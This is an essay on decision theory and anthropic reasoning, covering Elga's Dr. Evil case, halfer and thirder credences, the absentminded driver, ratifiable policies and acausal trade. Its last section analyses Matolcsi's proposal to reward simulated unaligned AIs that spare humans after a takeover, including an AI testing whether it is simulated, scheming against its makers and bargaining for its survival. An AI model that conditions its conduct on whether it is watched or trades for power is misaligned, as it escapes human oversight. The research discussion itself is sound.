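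In Weatherson's comparison, Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. At first she can give each face of the die a probability of 1/6. Then she learns that Mack won his bet, so the number on the die must be the number of the winning horse. She has no basis for assigning probabilities to which horse won, so she can no longer assign them to the die either. In Coma, whoever wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson argues that heads then becomes as uncertain as whether the person who woke is Al. He says that having no reason to raise or lower the 10% probability of heads is not a reason to keep it.

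Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reject the same claim because they think it assumes what Elga wants to prove. Let a be the credence that Al, on waking, gives to being Al before he learns that only one of the two has woken. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads in Coma should then be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 0.1 only if a is 1/2. If a is 0.9, it equals 0.5, and there is no inconsistency. When Azhar and colleagues raised this with Elga, he replied that one can avoid the circularity by accepting claim 3 as a premise that is appealing in its own right, but they do not find it so.

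These objections weaken Elga's proof more than his advice to Dr. Evil. Azhar and colleagues still regard an even split as a reasonable default when nothing favours either hypothesis, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Compliance also doesn't require an even split. If the threshold is 1/11, an agent that is 90% confident of being the base copy should still comply.

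Weatherson's position is more of a threat, because he would replace the single figure with a range. He thinks symmetry requires only that the range for being Al match the range for being the duplicate, so both could be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. In the first two cases, every figure in the range is above the 1/11 threshold, so the agent should comply. Only a range that extends below the threshold leaves the matter open. If the range is 0 to 1, no finite reward could settle it.

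### Telling the copies apart

Elga's principle applies only to copies in indistinguishable states, and Weatherson points out that this assumes a particular view of evidence. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what she knows, and two people can know different things even if everything seems the same to them. If part of a person's evidence is that she has hands, she can rule out being a handless brain in a vat. Weatherson doesn't think this refutes Elga, who would reject Williamson's view. But anyone who accepts Williamson's view has a reason to doubt that the trade works on the base copy, whose cooperation the simulator needs. The base copy might know that it is not simulated, and so be entitled to refuse, even though a simulated copy with the same experiences would wrongly think it knew the same thing.

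Copies can also differ in ordinary ways. Weatherson notes that whoever wakes in Al's bed has particular sensations and stray thoughts, and doesn't know that these are unrelated to whether he is Al. A simulator may get details wrong, or run copies that diverge from the base copy before the decision. A thirder, at least, can then ignore any copies that don't have its present evidence. If only m of the n copies have that evidence, it replaces n with m in the formula.

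It is less clear what halfers should do. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, notes that halfers disagree about how to extend their view beyond Sleeping Beauty and do not always give a full rule. Suppose q = 1/2 and the simulator, if it exists, runs nine copies, only one of which has the agent's evidence. A thirder's p is 1/3. One kind of halfer keeps the probability that the simulator exists at 1/2, because someone in the simulator's world has this evidence, and splits it equally between the original and the matching copy, so her p is 1/4. Another kind treats herself as a random draw from the original and any copies in her world. She would have this evidence in 2 cases out of 10 if the simulator existed, and for certain if not, so she lowers the probability that it exists to 1/6, and her p is 1/12. For this second kind of halfer, adding copies that lack the agent's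 evidence lowers p.

The simulator also has to guess what the base copy sees, because she has no access to its surroundings. Suppose she finds a million different histories equally plausible and spreads her copies evenly across them, so that only one copy in a million matches the agent's own history. If the agent knows no more than she does about which histories really occur, a base copy also had only a one-in-a-million chance of having the agent's history. For a thirder, the odds of being simulated therefore stay at qn to 1 rather than falling by a factor of a million.

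The odds that the agent is simulated fall if it can judge better than the simulator what unsimulated reality is like. Suppose it can work out that only 1,000 of those histories could really occur, all equally likely, and that its own is among them. Its history is then 1,000 times more likely for a base copy than for a simulated one. With q = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, the thirder's odds drop from 10,000 to 1 to 10 to 1, so p is about 0.91. This is still above a threshold of 1/11, so the thirder complies.

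The simulator doesn't have to reproduce the base copy exactly. She can run agents with quite different histories, provided neither they nor the base copy can tell from their evidence who is simulated. Elga's principle doesn't cover such agents, because their states differ. They have to reason from how likely their evidence would be if they were simulated and if they were not, which requires a view about what simulators tend to simulate.

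### Counting copies in an infinite universe

Both formulas also assume that the number of copies is finite. Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and gives each a hidden serial number, starting from 0 for the original. Indifference requires Morgan to give every number the same probability. She is certain to have some number, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is above zero. She therefore violates countable additivity, the standard axiom that the probability that one of a list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, have given up this axiom, but doing so has odd results.

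Weatherson illustrates one of them by giving Morgan a second hidden number, R, which, like her serial number L, has no upper limit. If she looks at L first and sees 57, then L is at least as large as R only if R is one of the 58 numbers from 0 to 57. Infinitely many other values are possible, so the probability is 0. If she looks at R first and sees 68, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that L is at least as large as R. The same holds for any other values, so Morgan can become certain of opposite answers depending on which number she looks at first.

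In a universe with infinitely many base copies and infinitely many simulated ones, p depends on the order in which the copies are listed. If the list repeats one base copy followed by ten simulated copies, the share of simulated copies approaches 10/11. If it repeats ten base copies followed by one simulated copy, the share approaches 1/11, exactly the threshold in the example. Both lists include every copy. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their decision problems end with probability 1, which keeps the expected number of copies finite.

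An agent can't always avoid this problem by assuming that the actual number is finite. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he makes two duplicates and rolls once for both. If they escape, he makes two duplicates of each, and he continues this way until he rolls a 6. The probability that he eventually stops is 1. Considering the next roll, each Odysseus expects to be tortured with probability 1/6. But whatever the final number of Odysseuses, more than half of them are tortured, because the last batch is always larger than all the earlier ones combined. The expected number of Odysseuses is also infinite, since the batches double while the chance of reaching the next one falls by only a sixth. A thirder's formula then divides infinity by infinity. The same happens if an agent considers ever larger numbers of simulations possible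 without lowering their probability fast enough.

To assign a value to p in such cases, the agent needs a measure, which is a way of weighting copies without counting them. It could take the share of simulated copies in a finite region and let the region grow. This works if the share approaches a limit, but the limit can depend on how the region grows, and universes with no spatial relation to each other don't fit into one region.

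Another option is to weight each copy by the length of the description needed to pick it out, halving the weight for each extra bit. Picking out one of 1,024 copies on a computer takes ten bits more than picking out the computer, so each copy gets 1/1,024 of the computer's weight, and together they weigh as much as a single copy would. On this measure, the simulator gains as little from extra copies as she does when the agent is a halfer. The base copy's weight relative to theirs depends on whether it takes more bits to describe a place in unsimulated reality or to describe a computer somewhere in that reality and the simulation running on it.

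## Predictors that do not run simulations

The argument so far assumes that someone runs copies of the agent. But a predictor might instead read the agent's source code, sequence its genes, or extrapolate from a million similar agents. Unless Aaronson is right that very accurate prediction always amounts to running a copy, an agent facing such a predictor has no copies, and CDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

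Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can still choose the policy that looks best in advance, if it has suitable beliefs about where it might be. They start from an older result about agents who face the same choice more than once.

### The absentminded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver going home from a bar. The first exit takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

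If he continues past each exit with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Suppose he has adopted that plan and reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so as a thirder, his credence that he is at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Turning off is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

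A policy that passes this test is called ratifiable. If an agent expects to follow the policy and considers only what a single act would cause here and now, it finds no act better than those the policy prescribes. A policy that randomises between two acts is therefore ratifiable only if the agent is indifferent between them.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable in this sense for an agent who uses thirding. The driver's two visits to an exit correspond to two exact copies of an agent. A slight change in his policy slightly changes his behaviour at every exit he reaches. The effect on his expected payoff is the sum of the effects at each exit, weighted by the number of times he expects to be there. A thirder's credences about which exit he is at are proportional to these expected numbers. So if a single act looks better to him than his policy, shifting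 the whole policy slightly towards that act would also have raised his expected payoff as calculated at the bar. No such shift can improve an optimal policy, so no single act looks better to him than following it.

This link does not hold for halfers. A halfer with the same plan has credence 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and turning off only 4/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

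The result also depends on the driver treating his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he instead assumes that whatever he decides now he will also do next time, the only stable policy is to turn off with probability 5/9, and its expected payoff in advance is about 1.19 rather than 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions appealing and neither universally valid. The first is the natural one for a causal reasoner, since turning off at one exit does not cause him to turn off at the other.

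### Parts of the world that depend on the agent

Cooper and colleagues generalise this setting by replacing exact copies with "dependants". A dependant is any part of the world whose behaviour depends, as far as the agent can tell, on the agent's policy. It could be a twin, a predictor or a simulation. The agent picks a policy, a dependence function F turns that policy into a policy for each dependant, and the dependants then act in turn until the problem ends.

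For an exact copy, F(p) = p, since the copy takes one box with the same probability p as the agent. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the probability that she fills the opaque box is F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. F gives the strength of the connection but not its mechanism, so a predictor who uses a brain scan and one who runs a simulation could have the same F.

In this setting, the agent scores a policy evidentially, by supposing that it will follow the policy and considering how the dependants would then behave. A causal planner might score the policy differently, since committing to take one box cannot affect a prediction based on her genes. The question is therefore whether a CDT agent with unusual beliefs about location can agree with a plan that an evidential reasoner would make in advance.

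A coin toss and one simulation are enough to model the 75% predictor, but other dependence functions are harder to translate into simulations.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the harder cases with a pair of twins who have robbed a bank. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate with her sister or testify against her. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming new memories, and decides on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

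| Dorothea's act | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates, whatever Dorothea does, and loses 2 by cooperating herself. In the first version of the story, Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

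F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so with probability only 5/6 each time, and if Dorothea is certain to defect, Theodora still cooperates with probability 1/6. Both awakenings have to go well, so the value of Dorothea's policy in advance is

3F(p)² + 2(1 − p)

No one in this story simulates anyone, but suppose that on each awakening Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. At least two of the three simulations would cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p). Dorothea can therefore reason as though her sister ran these simulations.

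In this model there are three simulated Dorotheas on each of two awakenings, plus Dorothea herself. A thirder gives each the same credence, so she thinks she is simulated with probability 6/7. She can then work out what cooperating would cause:

- If she is one of the simulations, her act matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. Theodora also has to cooperate on the other awakening, which has probability F(p). The gain is 3 × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) × F(p), or 4p(1 − p)F(p).
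- If she is Dorothea herself, cooperating costs her 2.

Her overall gain from cooperating rather than defecting is

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

A policy that randomises is ratifiable only where this gain is zero, at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Defecting with certainty is also ratifiable, because the gain from cooperating is negative when she expects to defect.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Theodora's chance per awakening | Value in advance | Causal gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? |
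|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | about 0 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | about 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

The best policy in advance is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and it is ratifiable, as the general result requires. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because one more vote would then change nothing, as with Neal's predictor who goes by the majority, while Dorothea herself would save 2 by defecting.

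### Which predictions an agent can treat as simulations

The translation worked because F is what one gets by sampling Dorothea's acts a fixed number of times and responding to the sample. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a translation exists exactly when the probability of each of the dependant's acts can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. The degree of the polynomial is the number of samples needed. Theodora's function seems to fail because of the term −(4/3)p³, but it can be rewritten using both p and 1 − p:

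F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

The same can be done for her probability of defecting.

Some simple functions cannot be reproduced by sampling the agent's choices. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent cooperates. The dependant is certain to cooperate if the agent randomises evenly, and certain to defect if the agent always makes the same choice. A dependant that relied on samples would have to defect whenever all the samples matched, because an agent who always makes the same choice produces only matching samples. But for any finite number of samples, an agent who randomises evenly will sometimes produce matching ones too, and the dependant would then defect when it should be certain to cooperate.

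When an exact translation is impossible, an approximate one may be enough. If F is continuous, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy never make F's value jump, the agent can imagine a dependant who samples the policy N times and applies F to the frequency of cooperation. As N grows, the imagined dependant's behaviour approaches the real one's. Cooper and colleagues show that some sequence of ratifiable policies in these approximate problems then converges on the set of policies that are best in advance.

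That is weaker than it sounds, because nearly any policy can be the limit of some such sequence. An approximation can stay very close to F and still have tiny wiggles, each of which can create a new ratifiable policy. The best policy differs from the others because it can be reached through every sequence of approximations, not only a specially chosen one.

If F is also differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every point, the agent doesn't need the limit. Its model of simulations only has to be accurate for small departures from the policy it expects to follow, and it would use a different model if it expected to follow a different policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a local model exists exactly where F is differentiable, and that every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable under it. They also give a rule that doesn't involve simulations. The rule weights each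 dependant by how strongly it responds to the agent's policy, and multiplies the usual thirder credences by those weights.

The second version of the twins' story illustrates these methods. Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with the square root of that probability, so she cooperates twice with probability 0.8p + 0.1 as well. In advance, Dorothea's policy is worth 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), which is highest, at 2.9, if she is certain to mean to cooperate (p = 1) and lowest, at 2.1, if she is certain to mean to defect (p = 0).

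A square root is not a polynomial, so the exact method fails. With one local simulation per awakening, Dorothea supposes that Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. She gives a credence of 2/3 to being one of the two simulations, where cooperating gains her 1.2, and 1/3 to being herself, where it costs her 1.6. On balance she gains 0.27, so cooperation is ratifiable. The other methods reach the same verdict through different credences:

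| How Dorothea models Theodora | Credence in being herself | Causal gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples per awakening | 1/2,001 | about 0.0004 |
| One local simulation per awakening | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Weights without simulations | 1/6 | 0.17 |

Each gain is 0.8 divided by the total weight of the places where Dorothea might be. The 0.8 is the rate at which her policy's value, calculated in advance, rises with p. In the first version of the story, the causal gain is likewise a seventh of that rate. The methods all agree because they set the agent's credences so that the causal calculation reproduces the slope of the value an evidential planner would have calculated.

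An agent has to reason as though the predictor samples its acts, even if she instead reads its source code and calculates its probabilities directly. A simpler approach would have the agent suppose that if it is the prediction, its choice becomes the whole policy to which the predictor responds. Cooper and colleagues test this approach on a problem in which the best policy takes one of two boxes more often than the other. An agent who reasoned this way would always want to take the less likely box for certain, so the best policy would not be ratifiable.

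### Permission without selection

When the method works, it shows that a causal reasoner who expects to follow the best policy has no reason to deviate from it, but not how she would come to expect this. In the first version of the twins' story, Dorothea could just as well expect to defect, find that defecting is the best response to that expectation, and end up with 2.08 instead of 2.19.

Cooperating 36% of the time has the lowest value of any policy open to Dorothea, yet it is ratifiable. The test only checks whether the slope at that policy favours a small change, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The policy is at least unstable. If Dorothea expected to cooperate slightly more than 36% of the time, cooperating would look better than defecting, and if she kept adjusting her expectation towards whichever act looked better, she would move up to 88%. If she started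 slightly below 36%, the same process would take her down to certain defection, where she would stay.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat CDT with thirding as an equilibrium concept, an alternative to optimality in advance rather than a way of computing it. Dorothea could also adopt a rule of following the ratifiable policy with the highest value in advance. But she would then be choosing the policy by the evidential planner's standard and using CDT only to confirm the choice.

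This gap arises when the effect of one act depends on what the agent does elsewhere, as it does with majorities and with a sister who has to cooperate twice. It doesn't arise with the 75% predictor, because the value of a policy rises at a constant rate with the probability of taking one box, so only one policy is ratifiable. The same is true when a simulator pays each copy for its own act.

In other problems, the best policy isn't even permitted. Suppose a predictor pays $10 only if the agent's policy is to go left or right with exactly even odds, and the agent also receives $1 for going left. The best policy is to toss a coin. But if the agent might be the one actually choosing a direction, going left gains it $1. To be indifferent between left and right, it would also have to believe that it might be the prediction, and that going right there makes the $10 more likely by just enough to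 cancel the $1. If the $1 were for going right, it would have to believe that going left in the prediction makes the $10 more likely. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs about location do not depend on the payoffs, so no single set of beliefs can make the agent indifferent in both cases.

The difficulty arises because this predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, from paying at exactly even odds to refusing at 50.1%. Cooper and colleagues prove an impossibility result for such discontinuous dependence, which covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and regards its act as influencing what that copy does. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in situations that have no chance of arising.

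The method also assumes that the agent and its dependants randomise independently. For example, suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the agent and the simulation toss independent coins, the agent can choose a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, any box the agent takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a causal reasoner can't stick to that policy, because whatever it believes about the simulation, at least one box has at least an even chance of holding $3 and so is worth more than $1. This could matter for artificial agents, since two copies of a program that start from the same random seed will make the same random choices.

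### Whether an agent should identify with a prediction

Even where the mathematics works, the agent needs a reason to hold the required beliefs. Cooper and colleagues offer one by suggesting that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent that is sure a prediction will match its act might then treat the prediction as it would an exact copy, and think that it could itself be an entity in the predictor's mind.

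A great deal depends on this for trade. Consider again agent T, for whom keeping its space-rich world is worth 1 unit and having S trade in return is worth 5 in expectation. Suppose that S runs no copies of T but predicts it fairly well, and trades with probability 0.9 if T trades and 0.1 if it doesn't. T can model the prediction as one simulation, which gives it a credence of 1/2 in being that prediction. If it is, trading raises the probability that S trades by 0.8, which is worth 4 units. If it is not, trading costs 1 unit. The expected gain is

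½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5

so T trades. In general, it trades if 5 times the increase in S's probability of trading is more than 1. An evidential reasoner would apply exactly the same test, although she would put the gain at 3 units. If T may identify with predictions, then, nobody has to simulate it, and CDT allows the very trade that it was supposed to rule out.

One argument for identification is that simulations vary in detail. A predictor who leaves out one detail after another will at some point be doing what most people would call calculating, and it would be odd if the agent's reason to cooperate vanished at some particular step. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) says he once made a similar complaint against CDT, that it shouldn't matter whether somebody simulates an agent or predicts it in another way, but he now thinks the complaint is wrong.

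Armstrong's post also describes a case in which simulation does make a difference. A being tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born with quite different values, and asks you to give those values some weight, as part of a deal that you and the other possible person would both have wanted. Armstrong argues that you gain nothing by agreeing, since you already exist with the values you have. But if the being had simulated both of you beforehand, your simulation could have gained by making the deal, so agreeing may be worthwhile if you might be that simulation. Simulation matters here because it puts somebody in a position to gain from agreeing, which a calculation of what you would have said does not do.

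An agent also has less reason to think it might be a figure in a predictor's notebook than to think it might be a simulated copy. Elga's even split applies only to people in subjectively indistinguishable states. A figure in a notebook has no subjective state, so an agent who is having experiences can rule out being one.

These beliefs can also conflict with what the agent sees. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can tell which twin she is by looking down. For CDT to permit cooperation, each must still give some credence to being in the other's position, so the approach cannot restrict her credence to positions that fit her evidence.

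Another difficulty is that the facts do not determine the credences. The table above gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3, 1/6 or 1/2,001 that she is herself, all in the same situation. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many such sets of beliefs, since one can always add a simulation whose act the dependant ignores. The choice doesn't affect which policies are ratifiable, but Dorothea could not work out from any fact about her sister how likely she is to be lying in her own bed. An agent that really might be one of a simulator's copies doesn't have this problem, because there is a fact about how many copies the simulator runs, even if the agent doesn't know it. Dorothea's credences look less like beliefs about where she is than a way of entering the evidential value of her policy into a causal formula.

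### Learning that a prediction follows the choice

*ACDT*, a forum post by Armstrong, proposes what he calls a "hack-y" decision theory that does not rely on an agent's beliefs about being somewhere else. In a diagram of causes and effects, CDT's "do" operator removes every arrow that points into the decision. An ACDT agent does the same, but then considers adding arrows from its decision to anything else in the diagram, including past events. It finds the diagram that best fits its experience and picks the act that has the best consequences in that diagram. ACDT does not specify what the extra arrows stand for.

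In Newcomb's problem, an ACDT agent would try taking one box a few times and both boxes a few times. It would find that its forecasts improve when its causal model includes an arrow from its choice to the prediction, and would settle on one box. This holds whether or not the predictor runs simulations. Against an identical copy, the agent would learn that the two always act alike, and cooperate. It differs from an evidential reasoner because it can also learn that an arrow does not improve its forecasts. In one of Armstrong's examples, a predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000, worded and timed so that paying is good evidence that her house is free of termites, though paying does nothing to get rid of them. After enough such letters, an ACDT agent learns that paying does not affect the termites, and refuses.

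One reader doubted that causality could be so flexible, and said he would find it easier to accept an acausal decision theory than a different causal structure. His objection is fair, because an arrow from a choice to an earlier prediction does not describe causation as most causal theorists understand it. They could say that Armstrong uses their formula without the view of causation behind it.

The more serious limitation for trade is that the agent has to learn its arrows from experience. It can observe the results of repeated Newcomb problems, but it never finds out whether a partner beyond its reach did anything in return, or even exists. Armstrong compares this to a Newcomb problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist and the agent never sees the result. He thinks an ACDT agent could come to trade in such conditions only gradually. It would first have to get used to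 predictors, and then learn to trust hypothetical arguments enough to apply them where no evidence could confirm them. Whether it got that far would depend on how it generalised from earlier cases, or on the starting assumptions its designers gave it.

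## A proposal to reward simulated AIs that spare humanity

Matolcsi published the most developed proposal for simulation-based trade in September 2024. In it, the agent is an AI that has taken over the world and does not share human values. The simulators live where things went better, and they want the AI to spare the humans in its power.

Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, an online discussion list. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) mentions it briefly as "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be simulated tries to please whoever might be simulating it. Before Matolcsi's post, Nate Soares argued in an essay that such ideas would not save anyone. Matolcsi wrote the post partly because he thought Soares had answered only the weaker versions.

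In one of those versions, humans ask the AI for half of the reachable universe, use their half to run many copies of it, and reward the copies that agree. If the rewards come to 1% of the universe, as Soares supposed, an AI that agrees ends up with 51% and one that refuses keeps everything, so the AI refuses. Matolcsi accepts this argument. In his plan, humans ask for a single planet instead, and the payment comes from worlds where humans never lost control.

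### The offer

An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its makers would want. Suppose humanity, or a civilisation like it, builds an aligned superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and then spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of these simulations an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

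To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to keep them from wiping themselves out. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If the simulators are convinced that the change binds the AI and its successors, they give it 10 planets in their own world. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is simulated, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

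An AI in unsimulated reality faces what looks like the same choice. If it complies, it gives up the Earth, receives nothing, and can still take the rest of the universe. With c = 1 planet and r = 10 planets, it should comply if its credence that it is simulated exceeds 1/11.

The 10 planets are in the simulators' own world, so the offer can appeal even to an AI that wants paperclips only in unsimulated reality. The deadline matters because an AI loses its reason to comply once it learns that it is the unsimulated copy. Matolcsi expects that copy to become increasingly confident that it is unsimulated as it spreads through space, because simulating so large a world would be a strange use of resources. By then, its own code prevents it from harming the humans.

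The rule against testing works in a similar way. An AI that tests whether it is simulated keeps the Earth if it isn't and loses the reward if it is. Refusing has the same payoffs, so if complying is better for the AI than refusing, it is also better than testing.

Matolcsi says he would reduce the 10-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would still pay 2 planets to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free, which raises the threshold to 1/3. He would pay up to 10 more planets if the AI improved life on Earth in ways that he would later approve of and that its inhabitants didn't much mind.

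The AI has to work out these terms without hearing from the simulators. Soares had argued that humans could not specify what they wanted precisely enough for an AI to build it, even if the AI were willing to bargain. Matolcsi thinks his plan avoids most of this difficulty, because he mainly asks the AI to leave people alone, and because guessing what a simulator would reward is like guessing which answers human trainers will approve, which AIs learn to do in training. He also says he published the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers.

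He would also ask an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task to hand power to an aligned successor, which would protect it. The simulators would guarantee the survival of an AI that did so, give a 50% chance to one that only left the humans alone, and at most 25% to one that did neither. Suppose that handing over power lowers such an AI's chance of survival by one percentage point if it is unsimulated. If it is simulated, handing over power raises the chance from 25% to 100%. It should therefore hand over power if its credence in being simulated is above 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.75), or about 1.3%. Matolcsi later accepted that other simulators might compete for such an AI, which makes this part of the plan less likely to work.

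Rewarding AIs after a takeover could encourage takeovers. Matolcsi therefore adds that an AI that could scheme against its makers but instead lets them correct its values should receive at least as large a reward. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before the correction and reward that copy.

### The AI's credence that it is simulated

Let w be the fraction of civilisations that succeed in aligning AI, and suppose that each of them simulates n takeovers. Suppose also that each of the others loses control to one unaligned AI. For every civilisation there are then, on average, wn simulated takeovers and 1 − w real ones. An AI that has just taken over and cannot tell which kind of takeover it was should have a credence of

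p = wn / (wn + 1 − w)

that it is simulated. Matolcsi gives an example in the comments in which half of civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 run a total of 100 simulated takeovers and 50 suffer real ones, so p = 100/150 = 2/3. Complying is then worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3 planets more than refusing.

The example assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance quantum events split the universe into branches that all exist. If the AI knows what the branches contain, it only has to divide its credence evenly among the takeovers, and halfers and thirders agree on the result.

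If there is only one civilisation, and w is the probability that it succeeds, the formula depends on thirding. An AI that reasons as a halfer keeps its credence that the civilisation succeeded at w. If the civilisation did succeed, only simulated AIs take over, so the halfer's credence that it is simulated is also w, however many simulations there are. In Matolcsi's example, that credence is 1/2. This case differs slightly from the earlier cases of simulation-based trade, in which the base copy existed whether or not the simulator did.

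The next table gives p for a thirder, or for any AI that knows that all the civilisations exist.

| Fraction that succeed (w) | 2 simulations each | 1,000 each | 1,000,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Matolcsi relies on this effect when he says the simulators can make up for a low rate of success by running more simulations. He would let them choose n and the size of the payment after they estimate how likely success had been.

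The AI also knows many facts that the formula leaves out, such as the strength of gravity on its planet, its makers' names and how many eyes they have. Matolcsi argues that these facts should not change its credence, because each would be about as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one. This argument holds only if the AI is no better than the simulators at judging which worlds really occur, as in the earlier case of a simulator who guesses at histories.

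### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the argument didn't need the simulations. Habryka called the idea of running millions of them "mostly a distraction". In their view, any benefit would come from humans in successful branches offering some of their resources to AIs in branches where humans lost. Soares added that an AI that cares about the outside world doesn't care how many of its instances are simulated.

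Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, made the point with an example in which Alice and Bob want the same pie. If Bob has a small chance of winning a fight over it, he can expect to negotiate a share roughly equal to that chance. Promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins does not get him a larger share. Bushnaq wrote that if humanity's share is only enough to survive for a year, humanity gets only that year.

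For a risk-neutral AI that uses the formula above, these critics are right about the number of copies. Its expected gain from complying is

(wnr − (1 − w)c) / (wn + 1 − w)

The numerator is the value per civilisation of a policy of complying, judged in advance, as a follower of UDT would calculate it. Because the denominator is always positive, the causal reasoner complies exactly when the follower of UDT does, and again only the total payment, n × r, matters.

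Suppose that w is 1/1,000 and that each successful civilisation has 10 million planets to give away. It could simulate one copy of the AI and give it all the planets, or simulate a million copies and give each one 10. With one copy, the AI's credence that it is simulated is 0.001, and complying is worth about 9,999 planets in expectation. With a million copies, its credence is 0.999 and complying is worth about 9.99 planets, so a risk-neutral AI complies in both cases.

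Other AIs would treat the two offers differently:

- An AI that ignores possibilities with a probability below 1% refuses the first offer and accepts the second.
- If the AI's utility is the square root of the number of planets it receives, the single copy gets about 3,162 units and the million copies get about 3.16 units each. For a thirder, the second offer is then 1,000 times as strong, so it works at much lower values of w.
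- An AI that wants to carry out a project that needs 1,000 planets has no use for 10, and only the first offer gives it a reason to comply.
- A risk-neutral halfer accepts only the first offer, for the reason given earlier.

Matolcsi, who preferred many copies, thought his critics were far too confident that the first AI to take over would be an ideal expected-utility maximiser that followed UDT. He saw a decent chance that it would follow something like CDT, which he considered very common among humans. Habryka disagreed, citing people's natural responses to threats as evidence that they do not follow CDT.

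For a causal reasoner, whether the successful humans run any simulations matters more than how many they run. If they only predict what the AI will do, without simulating it, an AI that follows CDT takes the Earth for itself, unless it accepts that it might itself be the prediction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments that accurate prediction is enough if the AI follows EDT or UDT and values resources roughly in proportion to their quantity. He added that prediction would let the humans avoid creating AIs that might be sentient. Matolcsi replied to Habryka that the humans might have to run simulations anyway to find out which AIs would comply.

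### How rare success might be

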